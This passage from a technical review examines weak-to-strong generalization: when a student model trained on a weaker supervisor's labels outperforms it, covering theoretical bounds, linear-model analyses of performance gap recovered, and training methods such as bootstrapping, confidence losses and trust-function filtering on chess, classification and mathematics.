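Balanced classes don't guarantee that a supervisor is right more than half the time on each class. A supervisor could score 60% overall by getting 85% of the "no" questions right but only 35% of the "yes" questions. Lang and colleagues' theorem would then not apply to the "yes" questions. This is less of a concern in reward modeling, because a model that scores each response separately prefers the same response regardless of their order.

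Having many possible answers causes several of the problems on chess. It makes the supervisor much more likely to be wrong more than half the time, and the error term in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's bound grows with the number of classes. Their ImageNet experiment had 1,000 classes and averaged at most 100 classifiers, and it was the only one in which the difference between misfit and gain didn't consistently shrink as they added classifiers. With hard labels, as on chess, KL(student ‖ supervisor) is also infinite if the student gives any probability to a move other than the supervisor's.

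Converting the puzzles to yes-or-no questions, as Burns and colleagues did for language datasets, would remove many of these problems. The model would see a position with one candidate move and judge whether the move is best. Similar positions with different best moves would still be a problem for expansion, as would sacrifices, where an easy pattern such as "don't lose the queen" suggests the wrong answer. Both Shin and colleagues and Oh and colleagues assume the easy pattern is reliable whenever it is present.

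The published chess results also fit poorly with the misfit bound. Agreement with the supervisor fell as students grew, which suggests that misfit rose. If the bound's conditions had held, the minimum PGR in the matching loss should have risen, but PGR in accuracy fell. The comparison is indirect, because agreement on the chosen move differs from misfit in squared error or KL divergence, but it gives no reason to think the conditions held.

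Preferences that mix several criteria can violate realizability. Suppose three people compare responses A, B and C. One cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares about brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares about tone and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each response one score can't reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. More training data or model capacity wouldn't fix that. The example doesn't show how often such cycles occur in real preference data, and rare ones might add only a little error.

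Mixed criteria also make an easy pattern less reliable. A supervisor that prefers longer responses is right when the longer response is also more accurate, and a student could learn to recognize accuracy from those pairs. But nearly every pair differs in length, so when the shorter response is more accurate, length misleads the supervisor instead of leaving it with no pattern to follow. Its errors are then predictable, and the student can copy them.

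Students can still improve on preference tasks. Le and colleagues' Llama reward models recovered most of the performance gap with naive finetuning, even though the misfit bound's conditions don't cover this case.

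## What theory predicts as the student grows

The theorems on misfit and expansion give conditions under which a student beats its supervisor, but they don't describe what happens as the student grows. Theorists can study this in linear models, where they can vary the student's size while keeping the supervisor fixed. In these models, PGR can rise, stay flat or fall as the student gets larger, depending on where the supervisor's errors lie and what keeps the student from copying them.

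### Missed truth and copied errors

A linear student predicts a weighted sum of fixed features, and each independent combination of features is a *direction* in which it can fit the labels. For a student that fits its weak labels as closely as its features allow, Li and Cai show that, in mean squared error,

student error = missed truth + copied error

Missed truth is the part of the correct answer that the student's features can't express. It is the ceiling's error, and the misfit bound assumes it is zero. Copied error is the part of the supervisor's error that the features can reproduce.

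In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervision with an error of 5 produces a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. This could happen if, for instance, the supervisor's error is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student misses part of the truth, which adds 2 to its own error. A student that can express only the smaller supervisor error then has a total error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can express only the larger has 2 + 4 = 6. PGR in squared error is 67% in the first case and −33% in the second.

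In this invented example, the supervisor's total error is 20 units, split across four directions as 2, 1, 4 and 13. A student with only the first direction misses 15 units of truth. As the student grows, the other three directions would add 8, 6 and 1 of those missing units.

| Directions the student can use | Missed truth (ceiling error) | Copied error | Student error | Reduction in error | PGR |
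|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 3 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 77% |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 63% |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The second direction improves the student and raises PGR. The third adds 6 units of truth and 4 of error. The student still improves, but PGR falls because the net gain of 2 units is only a third of the new truth. The fourth adds 1 unit of truth and 13 of error, which wipes out the gain. PGR would stay flat if every new direction had the same ratio of error to truth as the ones before it.

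Longer training can have the same effect as more directions, so stopping early makes a large student behave like a smaller one. When gradient descent starts from zero, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−*ψt*) of the supervisor's prediction in each direction after training time *t*, and *ψ* is larger in directions where the features vary more. Suppose *ψ* is 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the fourth. At *t* = 5, the student has learned 99% of the supervisor's prediction in the first direction and 5% in the fourth. It therefore copies 0.03 of the 13 units of error in the fourth direction. At *t* = 500, it copies 12.8 of them.

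*What Makes a Strong Model?* works through such a case, in which the supervisor and student have the same error in the directions that matter most. In the remaining directions, noise adds 1/2 to the supervisor's error and 2*δ*² to the student's, where *δ* measures how fully the student fits those directions. Ignoring smaller terms, the student has the lower error if *δ* is below 1/2. Noise adds 0.02 to the student's error when *δ* is 0.1 and 0.72 when *δ* is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the supervisor.

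The formula for student error changes when the student shrinks its labels, as it does under early stopping or a penalty on large weights. Li and Cai point out that weak labels can then partly cancel the student's own bias. Suppose the true value is 10 and the student learns half of any label. It predicts 5 when trained on the true label and 8 when trained on a supervisor's label of 16. The squared errors are 36 for the supervisor, 25 for the ceiling and 4 for the weakly supervised student, so PGR is 291%.

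### Random-feature networks and the limit on improvement

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study two-layer networks whose random first layer stays fixed while the second layer learns. A network's size is its number of random features. The supervisor has few features and learns from unlimited true labels, so its only flaw is its small size. The student has many more features and learns only from the supervisor. It still outperforms the supervisor if training stops early, so a weak-to-strong gain doesn't require pretraining.

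Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, make the student infinitely wide and calculate its error at every stopping time. They split the error into bias and variance. The bias comes mostly from parts of the true function that the student hasn't learned yet, so it falls during training. Meanwhile, the variance rises as the student picks up errors caused by the supervisor's particular random features. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error starts at 1 and converges to the supervisor's error if training continues indefinitely.

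Between those points the student can do much better. If all of the target has the same degree of complexity and the supervisor is wide enough to learn it, the best student error is of the same order as the square of the supervisor's. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.01, the student's can be roughly 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette derive their formulas for these networks using an approximation that they check in simulations but don't prove.

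In their formulas, no stopping time can bring the student below the square, whatever the target. A perfect ceiling turns this into a limit on PGR:

| Supervisor error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |

The highest possible PGR depends only on the supervisor. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that stronger supervisors raised PGR on classification and chess, but the result doesn't predict a trend with student size because the student in the theory is infinitely wide. Oliveira and Paquette expect finite students to behave similarly once they are large enough to learn the target.

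Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for a much broader class of models, including students whose features come from pretraining. The student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does. To see why, treat each function as a vector, and let the true function have length 1. A supervisor that has learned as well as its features allow is the projection of the true function onto the span of those features. If its squared error is *T*, the projection has length √(1 − *T*). A student that starts from zero and moves toward the supervisor's labels never becomes longer than this projection. Its distance from the true function is therefore at least 1 − √(1 − *T*), and its squared error is at least *T*²/4. Better features can change the student's direction, but they can't remove this limit on its length.

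Targets with several components are harder. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which most of the target is simple and a small part is too complex for the supervisor to learn. The best student then improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor, however many dimensions the data have, because the labels contain little of the complex part. In a second example, the supervisor learns both parts, but the student takes so long to learn the small complex part that by then it has copied the supervisor's errors on the large simple part. The student's best error is on the order of the supervisor's error to the power 5/3. If the supervisor's error is 0.001, the student's is about 0.00001, ten times the square of the supervisor's error.

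### Errors that average out

A supervisor can also be wrong because it learned from too few or noisy examples. *Discrepancies are Virtue*, by Dong and colleagues, studies this kind of error. Finetuning often changes a model along only a few directions (their number is its *intrinsic dimension*), and the supervisor and student may use different ones. The student inherits the supervisor's noise in the directions they share. In the other directions, the noise acts like random label error, which averages out with more labels.

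Suppose the supervisor's noise adds 1 unit of error, spread evenly over ten directions. The student also uses ten directions, shares four of them with the supervisor, and learns from 1,000 weak labels. It inherits 0.4 units of error from the shared directions. Ordinary least squares multiplies the other 0.6 by roughly 10/1,000, the ratio of directions to labels, which leaves about 0.006. If a larger student shared only two directions with the supervisor, it would inherit 0.2. If it kept all of the supervisor's directions and added new ones, it would inherit the full unit and gain nothing. In this theory, a larger student does better only if its features become less like the supervisor's.

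In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024), Wu and Sahai study a student that has enough features to reproduce its supervisor exactly. It fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, with the smallest possible weights. The data varies far more along a few directions than along the rest. Although the weak labels are barely better than guesses, the student's accuracy rises from random guessing to perfect as the number of labels grows, under suitable assumptions about how the sizes of the model and the data grow together. This overfitting is called benign because the student can use the many minor directions to fit wrong labels with little effect on its answers to new questions.

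This result seems to conflict with one from Medvedev and colleagues only because the two use different measures. They show that a student can't reach a small error when its supervisor is only slightly better than chance. Their limit concerns squared error, which depends on the size of a prediction, whereas accuracy on a yes-or-no question depends only on its sign. A model that always predicts one hundredth of the true value has a squared error of 0.98 on the scale above, but it gets every answer right.

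### When more weak labels or a wider student hurts

Having too few weak labels can also keep a student from copying its supervisor, even without early stopping or penalties. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) remove both and give the supervisor and student the same linear features. If the student has at least as many weak labels as parameters, it reproduces the supervisor exactly and gains nothing. With fewer labels, it can't copy exactly and keeps more of the supervisor's prediction in directions where the data vary most. This helps if those directions contain more signal and the others more noise.

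They simulated models with 400 parameters and a supervisor trained on 200 noisy examples. In one setting, students with fewer than about 17 weak labels did worse than the supervisor, and students with more did better, until the gain shrank to zero near 400 labels. In a noisier setting, where the variance fell more steeply from one direction to the next, the student did better than the supervisor with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more.

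A second model varies the width of the student. The truth depends on 20 of 400 inputs, the supervisor has 16 random features, and the student trains on 200 weak labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas then give the following results:

| Student's random features | Compared with the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 25 | Worse |
| About 25 to 95 | Better |
| About 95 to 430 | Worse |
| More than about 430 | Better |

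With too few features, the student misses part of the true signal. Past 95 features, it copies too many errors and its fit becomes unstable, especially near 200, where the numbers of features and labels are equal. Well beyond that point, the number of labels limits the copying, and adding features only makes the fit steadier. Zeinalpour and Najafi call whichever resource is scarcer the *active bottleneck*. An intermediate amount of that resource works best, while more of the other resource helps. A study would therefore find that size hurts if it tested only students with 50 and 300 features, but that it helps if it tested only 300 and 600.

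The theorem gives the direction of the change in squared error, but not its size or the PGR. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite evidence from real language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025). That study found that beyond some point, adding more supervisor-labeled examples pushed the student's gain toward zero, even when the student was much larger than the supervisor.

### Scaling exponents

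If a model's error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*γ*) as the number of training examples *n* grows, *γ* is its scaling exponent. With enough examples, a higher exponent outweighs any constant-factor advantage in error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Ildiz and colleagues as showing that, in linear regression without a penalty on large weights, a supervisor's labels can train a better model than true labels do but can't improve the exponent.

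Wu and colleagues find that the exponent can improve once both models have random features and a ridge penalty on large weights. What happens depends on the supervisor:

- If researchers chose the supervisor's width and penalty optimally, no student has a better exponent.
- If noise dominates its error, a student with the right width and penalty always has a better one. It can reach the best exponent that any method could achieve, even when the supervisor's own error doesn't shrink at all as data grow.
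- If bias dominates, a student can improve the exponent only in some settings, which require a wider student and a sufficiently smooth target.

A supervisor with too small a penalty might have an exponent of 0.2 on a task where the best possible exponent is 2/3. A thousand times more data would then reduce the supervisor's error by a factor of about 4 and a well-chosen student's by a factor of 100.

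The exponent improves only when the student is effectively simpler than its supervisor, taking width, penalty and amount of data together. If weak labels are practically unlimited, only width limits the student's complexity, so the student needs *fewer* features than the supervisor. "Stronger" in this setting can mean better regularized rather than larger.

Exponents predict PGR only indirectly. If the student's and the ceiling's errors both shrink faster than the supervisor's, PGR approaches 1. If all three shrink at the same rate, PGR can converge to any value. In both kinds of result, the amount of data also grows, usually with the models' sizes tied to it, so neither describes what happens when a larger student trains on the same labels.

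### Why improvement can be common and still limited

Some of these results make improvement in linear models look nearly inevitable. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, if the data's variance falls off slowly enough from one direction to the next, the student outperforms its supervisor whenever the number of weak labels is a fixed fraction of the number of parameters. Wu and colleagues' student can always improve on a supervisor dominated by noise, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* describes its condition as easy to satisfy. Medvedev and colleagues, however, prove strict limits. These results rest on very different assumptions.

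| Result | What varies | What stays fixed or is assumed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Supervisor width, training time | Very wide student, unlimited data, no label noise | Squared error; PGR if the ceiling is known |
| *Discrepancies are Virtue* | Overlap between the models' features | Both models can express nearly all of the truth | Excess squared error, and PGR from it |
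| *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* | Number of weak labels | Student can express its supervisor and fits every label | Accuracy |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Number of weak labels, student width | Supervisor; no penalty or early stopping | Whether squared error falls |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Amount of data | Linear regression without a penalty | Exponent of squared error |
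| Wu and colleagues | Amount of data | How widths and penalties grow with the data | Exponent of squared error |

Part of the explanation is that PGR can be positive but low. If the supervisor's error is 0.9, a student error of 0.85 counts as an improvement and is well within Medvedev and colleagues' limit.

The source of the supervisor's error matters more. Wu and colleagues describe students whose error goes to zero while the supervisor's doesn't. Medvedev and colleagues rule this out, but they assume a different kind of supervisor. Theirs learns from unlimited true labels and makes the best possible use of its features, so it errs only because it is too small, and the labels it gives the student lack part of the truth. Wu and colleagues' supervisor has fitted the noise in a limited sample, so its labels contain the truth plus noise that a student can filter out.

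The supposedly inevitable gains also depend on how the student is trained. Someone has to choose a suitable penalty, stopping time or number of labels, which is hard without true labels. Without any such limit, the student copies the supervisor and gains nothing.

### What could match classification and chess

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three task families. This rules out the simplest linear model, in which a larger student keeps its old features and adds new ones. In the four-direction example, such a student fits the weak labels more closely as it grows. If linear models describe OpenAI's students at all, the larger ones must have features that make the supervisor's errors harder to learn, not just more features.

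On classification, PGR would rise if larger students expressed more of the truth while sharing fewer of the directions in which the supervisor errs, as in *Discrepancies are Virtue*.

Oliveira and Paquette's example of a target partly beyond the supervisor is the closest match for chess. If a small model can't represent the tactics that decide a puzzle, its moves contain little information about them. As the student grows, its error then levels off while the ceiling keeps improving, so PGR falls. The match is imperfect because students in the theory learn everything from the labels, whereas OpenAI's students had already seen chess games in pretraining.

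This explanation requires supervisors to fail for different reasons on the two tasks. Researchers could check that without large models by finetuning the same small model on, say, ten separate samples of true labels and letting the copies vote. If each copy is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 75% of the time, much of the error comes from the particular sample, and a student could average it out. If the majority is right only 61% of the time, the copies share their errors, and the labels lack what the student would need to correct them. The theory fits the opposite trends if voting helps much more on classification than on chess.

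A second experiment would distinguish this account of chess from the others. Researchers would use one supervisor to train students of several sizes on different numbers of weak labels, and score them against true labels throughout training. If larger students lose PGR because they copy the supervisor more as training continues, most of the decline should disappear when each student is scored at its best step. If the supervisor's labels lack the necessary information, the decline should remain at the best step and with any number of labels, and only a better supervisor should raise the students' accuracy. If the number of labels is what limits PGR, changing it should change the student size at which PGR starts to fall. Burns and colleagues trained every chess student on the same number of weak labels, so their results can't test this last prediction.

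## Training changes that alter the effect of the gap

Several training methods either discourage students from copying their supervisors or improve the labels, while keeping the same original supervisor and final student. Where each method helps is evidence about why wide gaps hurt. Discouraging copying should help most at the widest gaps if the cause is that students copy their supervisors' errors, but students need better labels if the cause is that the labels contain too little information.

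### Chains of intermediate students

In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, up to the largest. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes on chess, so each chain had three training runs, each with 50,000 new puzzles. Only the first supervisor in the chain was trained on true labels.

Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for larger students. Student accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, whereas it had flattened with naive finetuning. The first supervisor's labels were therefore good enough to produce, through a series of intermediate models, a much more accurate student than training on those labels directly. The additional chess ability must have come from the intermediate models' pretraining.

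The last supervisor in the chain is both more accurate than the first and closer in size to the final student, so the experiment doesn't prove that small gaps are better in themselves.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense because naive PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened. But bootstrapping should help even if PGR is the same at every gap, because each model after the first learns from a better supervisor. For example, suppose a weak reward model scores 60%, three larger models have ceilings of 64%, 68% and 72%, and PGR is always 10%. Training the largest model directly on the weak model's labels brings it to 61.2%. Training the three models in sequence, each on labels from the one before, brings them to 60.4%, 61.2% and 62.2%, for an overall PGR of 19%.

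Either the extra point was too small to detect, or the later links recovered less than 10%. They might well recover less, because an intermediate student passes on the errors that were easy for it to learn, and these may be easy for the next student to learn too.

### Rewarding the student for its own answers

The auxiliary confidence loss keeps the supervisor but weakens its hold on the student. EleutherAI gave the weak label and the student's own answer equal weight, but Burns and colleagues varied the weight, α:

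training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's hardened answer

The hardened answer is the student's own prediction turned into 0 or 1, with the cutoff set so that half of each batch gets a 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student's hardened answer is "no", or 0. Naive finetuning trains the student toward 0.7. If α, the weight on the student's answer, is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175. With α at 0.5, it is 0.35. Once α reaches 0.5, the target is closer to the student's answer in every disagreement, unless the supervisor is completely certain. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, when the student can learn from them what the task is.

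The confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language classification from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also helped little or hurt on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

The large-gap result is good evidence that copied errors were limiting the accuracy of naively finetuned students. The confidence loss used the same labels as naive finetuning, so the missing accuracy can't have been due to a lack of information in the labels. Students trained with the confidence loss also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. At large gaps, stopping their training at the best point according to true labels added only about 5 percentage points of PGR, compared with 15 for naive students.

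Reinforcing a student's answers helps only if they are better than the supervisor's, which is more likely for a large student. But the largest students also had a higher α, which may explain part of the difference between large and small students. The half-and-half cutoff assumes balanced classes, and Burns and colleagues consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers. Chess has too many possible moves, so nobody knows whether the same loss would have reversed the decline there.

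The effects were smaller in later tests. EleutherAI saw little difference with an 8-billion-parameter student, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports mixed results with Qwen-14B. The table shows Qwen-14B's PGR under two supervisors, including results for the paper's own method.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 46% | 61% | 65% |
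| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21% | 21% | 45% |

On average, the confidence loss added 10 percentage points of PGR under the stronger supervisor and only 2 under GPT-2, where the gap was wider. BoolQ accounts for most of the difference. The naive student under GPT-2 scored only 66% on BoolQ, so many of its own answers were wrong, and reinforcing them made it worse than its supervisor. These results show that a wide gap alone isn't enough for the confidence loss to work, though they don't contradict the original results, which came from much larger students.

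### Using the student's answers only where it knows them

Selective training is meant to predict which of the student's answers can be trusted. The student first answers science questions from ARC, and the researchers use the true answers to mark which ones it got right. They then train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate for a new question is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

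Selective training beat naive finetuning on all three datasets under both supervisors. It raised accuracy more at the wider gap, by 3.8 points under GPT-2 and 2.5 under Qwen-1.8B, but it raised PGR more at the narrower gap, by an average of 15 percentage points under GPT-2 and 24 under Qwen-1.8B.

Some of the benefit comes from the extra true labels rather than the selection. In a control experiment under Qwen-1.8B, the student learned to predict what it knew about ARC but still trained on every weak label. That alone produced about 60% of the improvement in PGR. After training on ARC, the student's estimates of what it knew ranked SciQ questions well, with an AUC of 0.89, but did no better than chance on GSM8K mathematics problems.

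### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave the training loss alone and filter the weak labels:

1. They run the supervisor on questions with known answers and record which ones it gets right.
2. They train a small neural network, the *trust function*, to predict whether an answer is right. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of the answer, and its output is a score from 0 to 1.
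3. They score the supervisor's labels on new questions and train the student only on those with the highest scores.

The naive student trains on the same number of examples (50,000 for chess), chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on the test puzzles and the PGR calculated from it. The Qwen3 supervisor scored 6.9% and the OLMo2 supervisor 28.5%.

| Supervisor → student | Ceiling | Naive | Trust-filtered | Naive PGR | Filtered PGR |
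|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B → 1.7B | 23.0% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 94% | 115% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 4B | 36.3% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | 37.0% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 89% | 103% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 39.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 95% | 113% |
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 52.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 35% | 52% |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 54.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 38% | 50% |

Filtering helped every student, but its benefit did not grow steadily with student size. About 95% of the labels it kept from the Qwen3 supervisor were correct. A simpler filter, which keeps the labels the supervisor is most confident about, did slightly better for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen student (36.9%) and worse for the rest. Burns and colleagues tried a similar filter on language and chess in 2023 and found that it helped only when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy.

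A student's PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is the score from only one way of training the model on true labels, and a better choice of examples can produce a higher one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this by keeping the filtered puzzles and replacing the supervisor's moves with the true ones. Trained this way, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6%. With that score as the ceiling, the PGR of the student trained on the supervisor's moves falls from 113% to 101%, so nearly all of the excess over 100% came from the choice of puzzles.

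The filter favors easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the largest student's result. When that student trained on ordinary weak labels for randomly chosen puzzles with the same spread of difficulty, it scored 35.9%, below the naive result.

Some of the filtered labels may also be better than the official answers. Many of the retained moves that the dataset marks as wrong got a higher rating from a chess engine than the official moves did. Consistent with this, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 38.0% with the supervisor's moves and 36.2% with the official ones.

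### Do these results change the 2023 picture of chess?

The Qwen3 results look like the opposite of the original chess finding, but trust functions can't explain the difference, because naive PGR was already high and did not fall steadily as student size increased. The setup differs from OpenAI's in ways that could explain the naive PGR results.

OpenAI's prompts matched the format of the pretraining games. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead list the pieces and their squares, and every untrained model scored 0.0% in that format. Students therefore had to learn to read the position and write a move, which they can partly learn even from bad moves. If the Qwen3 supervisor was about as accurate on the training puzzles as on the test, 93% of the naive students' labels were wrong. The largest student still came within 2 points of its ceiling.

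Accuracy also rose abruptly with the amount of training. With true labels, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 4.0% after 5,000 puzzles and 28.4% after 10,000. The supervisors trained on only 10,000 labeled puzzles, whereas the students had 50,000. With 50,000 true labels, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 14.9%, so part of the gap between it and its students came from training rather than capability.

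The Qwen ceilings also rose by less than 4 points from the 4-billion to the 14-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI's kept rising with model size. PGR falls when a student improves too little to keep up with its ceiling, and a small rise in the ceiling is easier to match. The OLMo2 ceilings are higher, and the OLMo2 students recovered only about half of the gap even with filtering.

These experiments show that low PGR is not inherent to chess puzzles. They don't overturn the original finding that PGR declines with student size. Overturning it would require students of many sizes, a supervisor trained on as many puzzles as the students, and prompts in the original format.

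Uzunoğlu and colleagues also combined filtering with bootstrapping. Each student in the Qwen3 series became the supervisor of the next.

| Student | Naive, directly from 0.6B | Naive chain | Trust-filtered, directly from 0.6B | Trust-filtered chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.0% | 30.1% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| 8B | 33.7% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 40.1% |
| 14B | 38.1% | 39.1% | 44.1% | 48.2% |

With filtering, the chain's advantage grew from 1.5 to 4.1 points as student size increased. Bootstrapping's advantage also grew with student size in OpenAI's experiment. Without filtering, the chain's advantage was largest for the smallest of the three students. The chain also beat a direct step across a small gap, in which filtered labels from the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model brought the largest student to 46.1%.

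Training the supervisor and the trust function takes many true labels, and the trust function has to learn each new supervisor's activations. In one test, the trust function's AUC was 0.84 with 1,000 labeled puzzles and 0.96 with 50,000. Anyone with that many labels could train the student on them directly. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 38.7% with 25,000 true labels and 35.4% with 50,000 filtered weak ones. Trust functions would be more useful if they worked with few labels or transferred from other data, but one trained on chess was barely better than chance on multiple-choice questions.

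### Trust functions on questions and mathematics

For multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on one benchmark, MMLU, and applied it to five others. Every student's average accuracy came within one percentage point of the ceiling. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student, filtering raised PGR from 83% to 99%. Recovery, which is measured from the student's untrained accuracy, rose from 12% to 96%.

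Most of that improvement comes from OpenBookQA, where naive finetuning lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2% and filtering raised it to 78.8%. On the other four datasets, filtering improved on naive finetuning by 0.6 to 3.0 points.

The trust function also did suspiciously well on OpenBookQA, where it separated right from wrong answers perfectly. It was almost perfect on the two ARC datasets, but its AUC for the same supervisor was only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to MMLU's roughly 100,000 training questions, but the large training file distributed with MMLU draws partly on ARC and OpenBookQA. If they used that file, the trust function may have learned from true labels for the same questions it later scored. In that case, SciQ and SocialIQA are the fairer tests, and filtering added 1.7 and 1.1 points on them.

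On competition mathematics, students trained by reinforcement learning on the supervisor's answers. The trust function had learned from MATH, an easier set of problems.

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Ceiling | Naive PGR | Filtered PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | 4.3% | 22.9% | 82% | 95% |
| Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3% | 27.4% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B → 8B | 10.9% | 28.7% | 92% | 96% |

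The bottom two rows use the same student. Filtering raised its accuracy by 0.6 points under the weaker supervisor and 0.7 under the stronger one, so the effect of filtering hardly depended on the gap. In another test, on MATH itself, Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B. Naive training left the student slightly worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −7%, and filtering raised PGR to 92%.

True labels also helped set the number of training examples. For the multiple-choice tasks, this was the number of questions the supervisor had answered correctly, up to 2,000. Every method got the same number, so this doesn't favor trust functions over naive finetuning. But a developer without true labels would have to guess how many examples to use.

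### Returning hard problems to the training data

Filtering tends to discard hard questions, which may be the ones a strong student most needs. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a two-stage method for mathematics. The supervisor writes ten step-by-step solutions to each problem, and its confidence is the share that reach the most common answer. The student trains on the problems where that share is above a threshold. It then answers the discarded problems, and those it answers consistently go back into the data. A fresh copy of the student trains on the combined set.

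| Pair and benchmark | Supervisor | Ceiling | Naive PGR | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 66% | 120% | 127% |

These are the best results over several thresholds, which Shi and colleagues compared on the test set, so true labels helped choose the reported figures. Across thresholds, PGR on MATH after stage one ranged from −13% to 113% for Llama and from 7% to 120% for DeepSeek. The best threshold was 70% agreement for Llama and 30% for DeepSeek, so a developer couldn't just reuse one model's setting for the other.

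The MATH test has only 500 problems, so sampling error for the DeepSeek student is about 1.8 points of accuracy, or 22 points of PGR. When Shi and colleagues tested the same models on a set about ten times larger, PGR fell from 127% to 107%, and PGR after stage one fell from 120% to 99%.

Results slightly above 100% may still be real, because the ceiling model learned from the benchmark's own solutions, and the supervisor's could be easier for a language model to learn from. The written steps clearly matter: when Shi and colleagues trained a student on GSM8K answers without any reasoning, it scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%.

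The data also support their concern about hard problems. As they raised the threshold on MATH, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. At the strictest threshold, the Llama student did worse than its supervisor even though it trained on the most accurate labels, so label accuracy alone doesn't determine the gain.

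The models in both mathematics pairs differ about ninefold in parameters, so these pairs don't show how the method performs at wider or narrower gaps. Shi and colleagues varied the student's size on SciQ, with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The method raised PGR from 56% to 66% for a 7-billion-parameter student and from 49% to 61% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger student's PGR rose more but remained lower. Accuracy improved by only 0.6 and 1.1 points, respectively, which is too little to establish a trend from two students.
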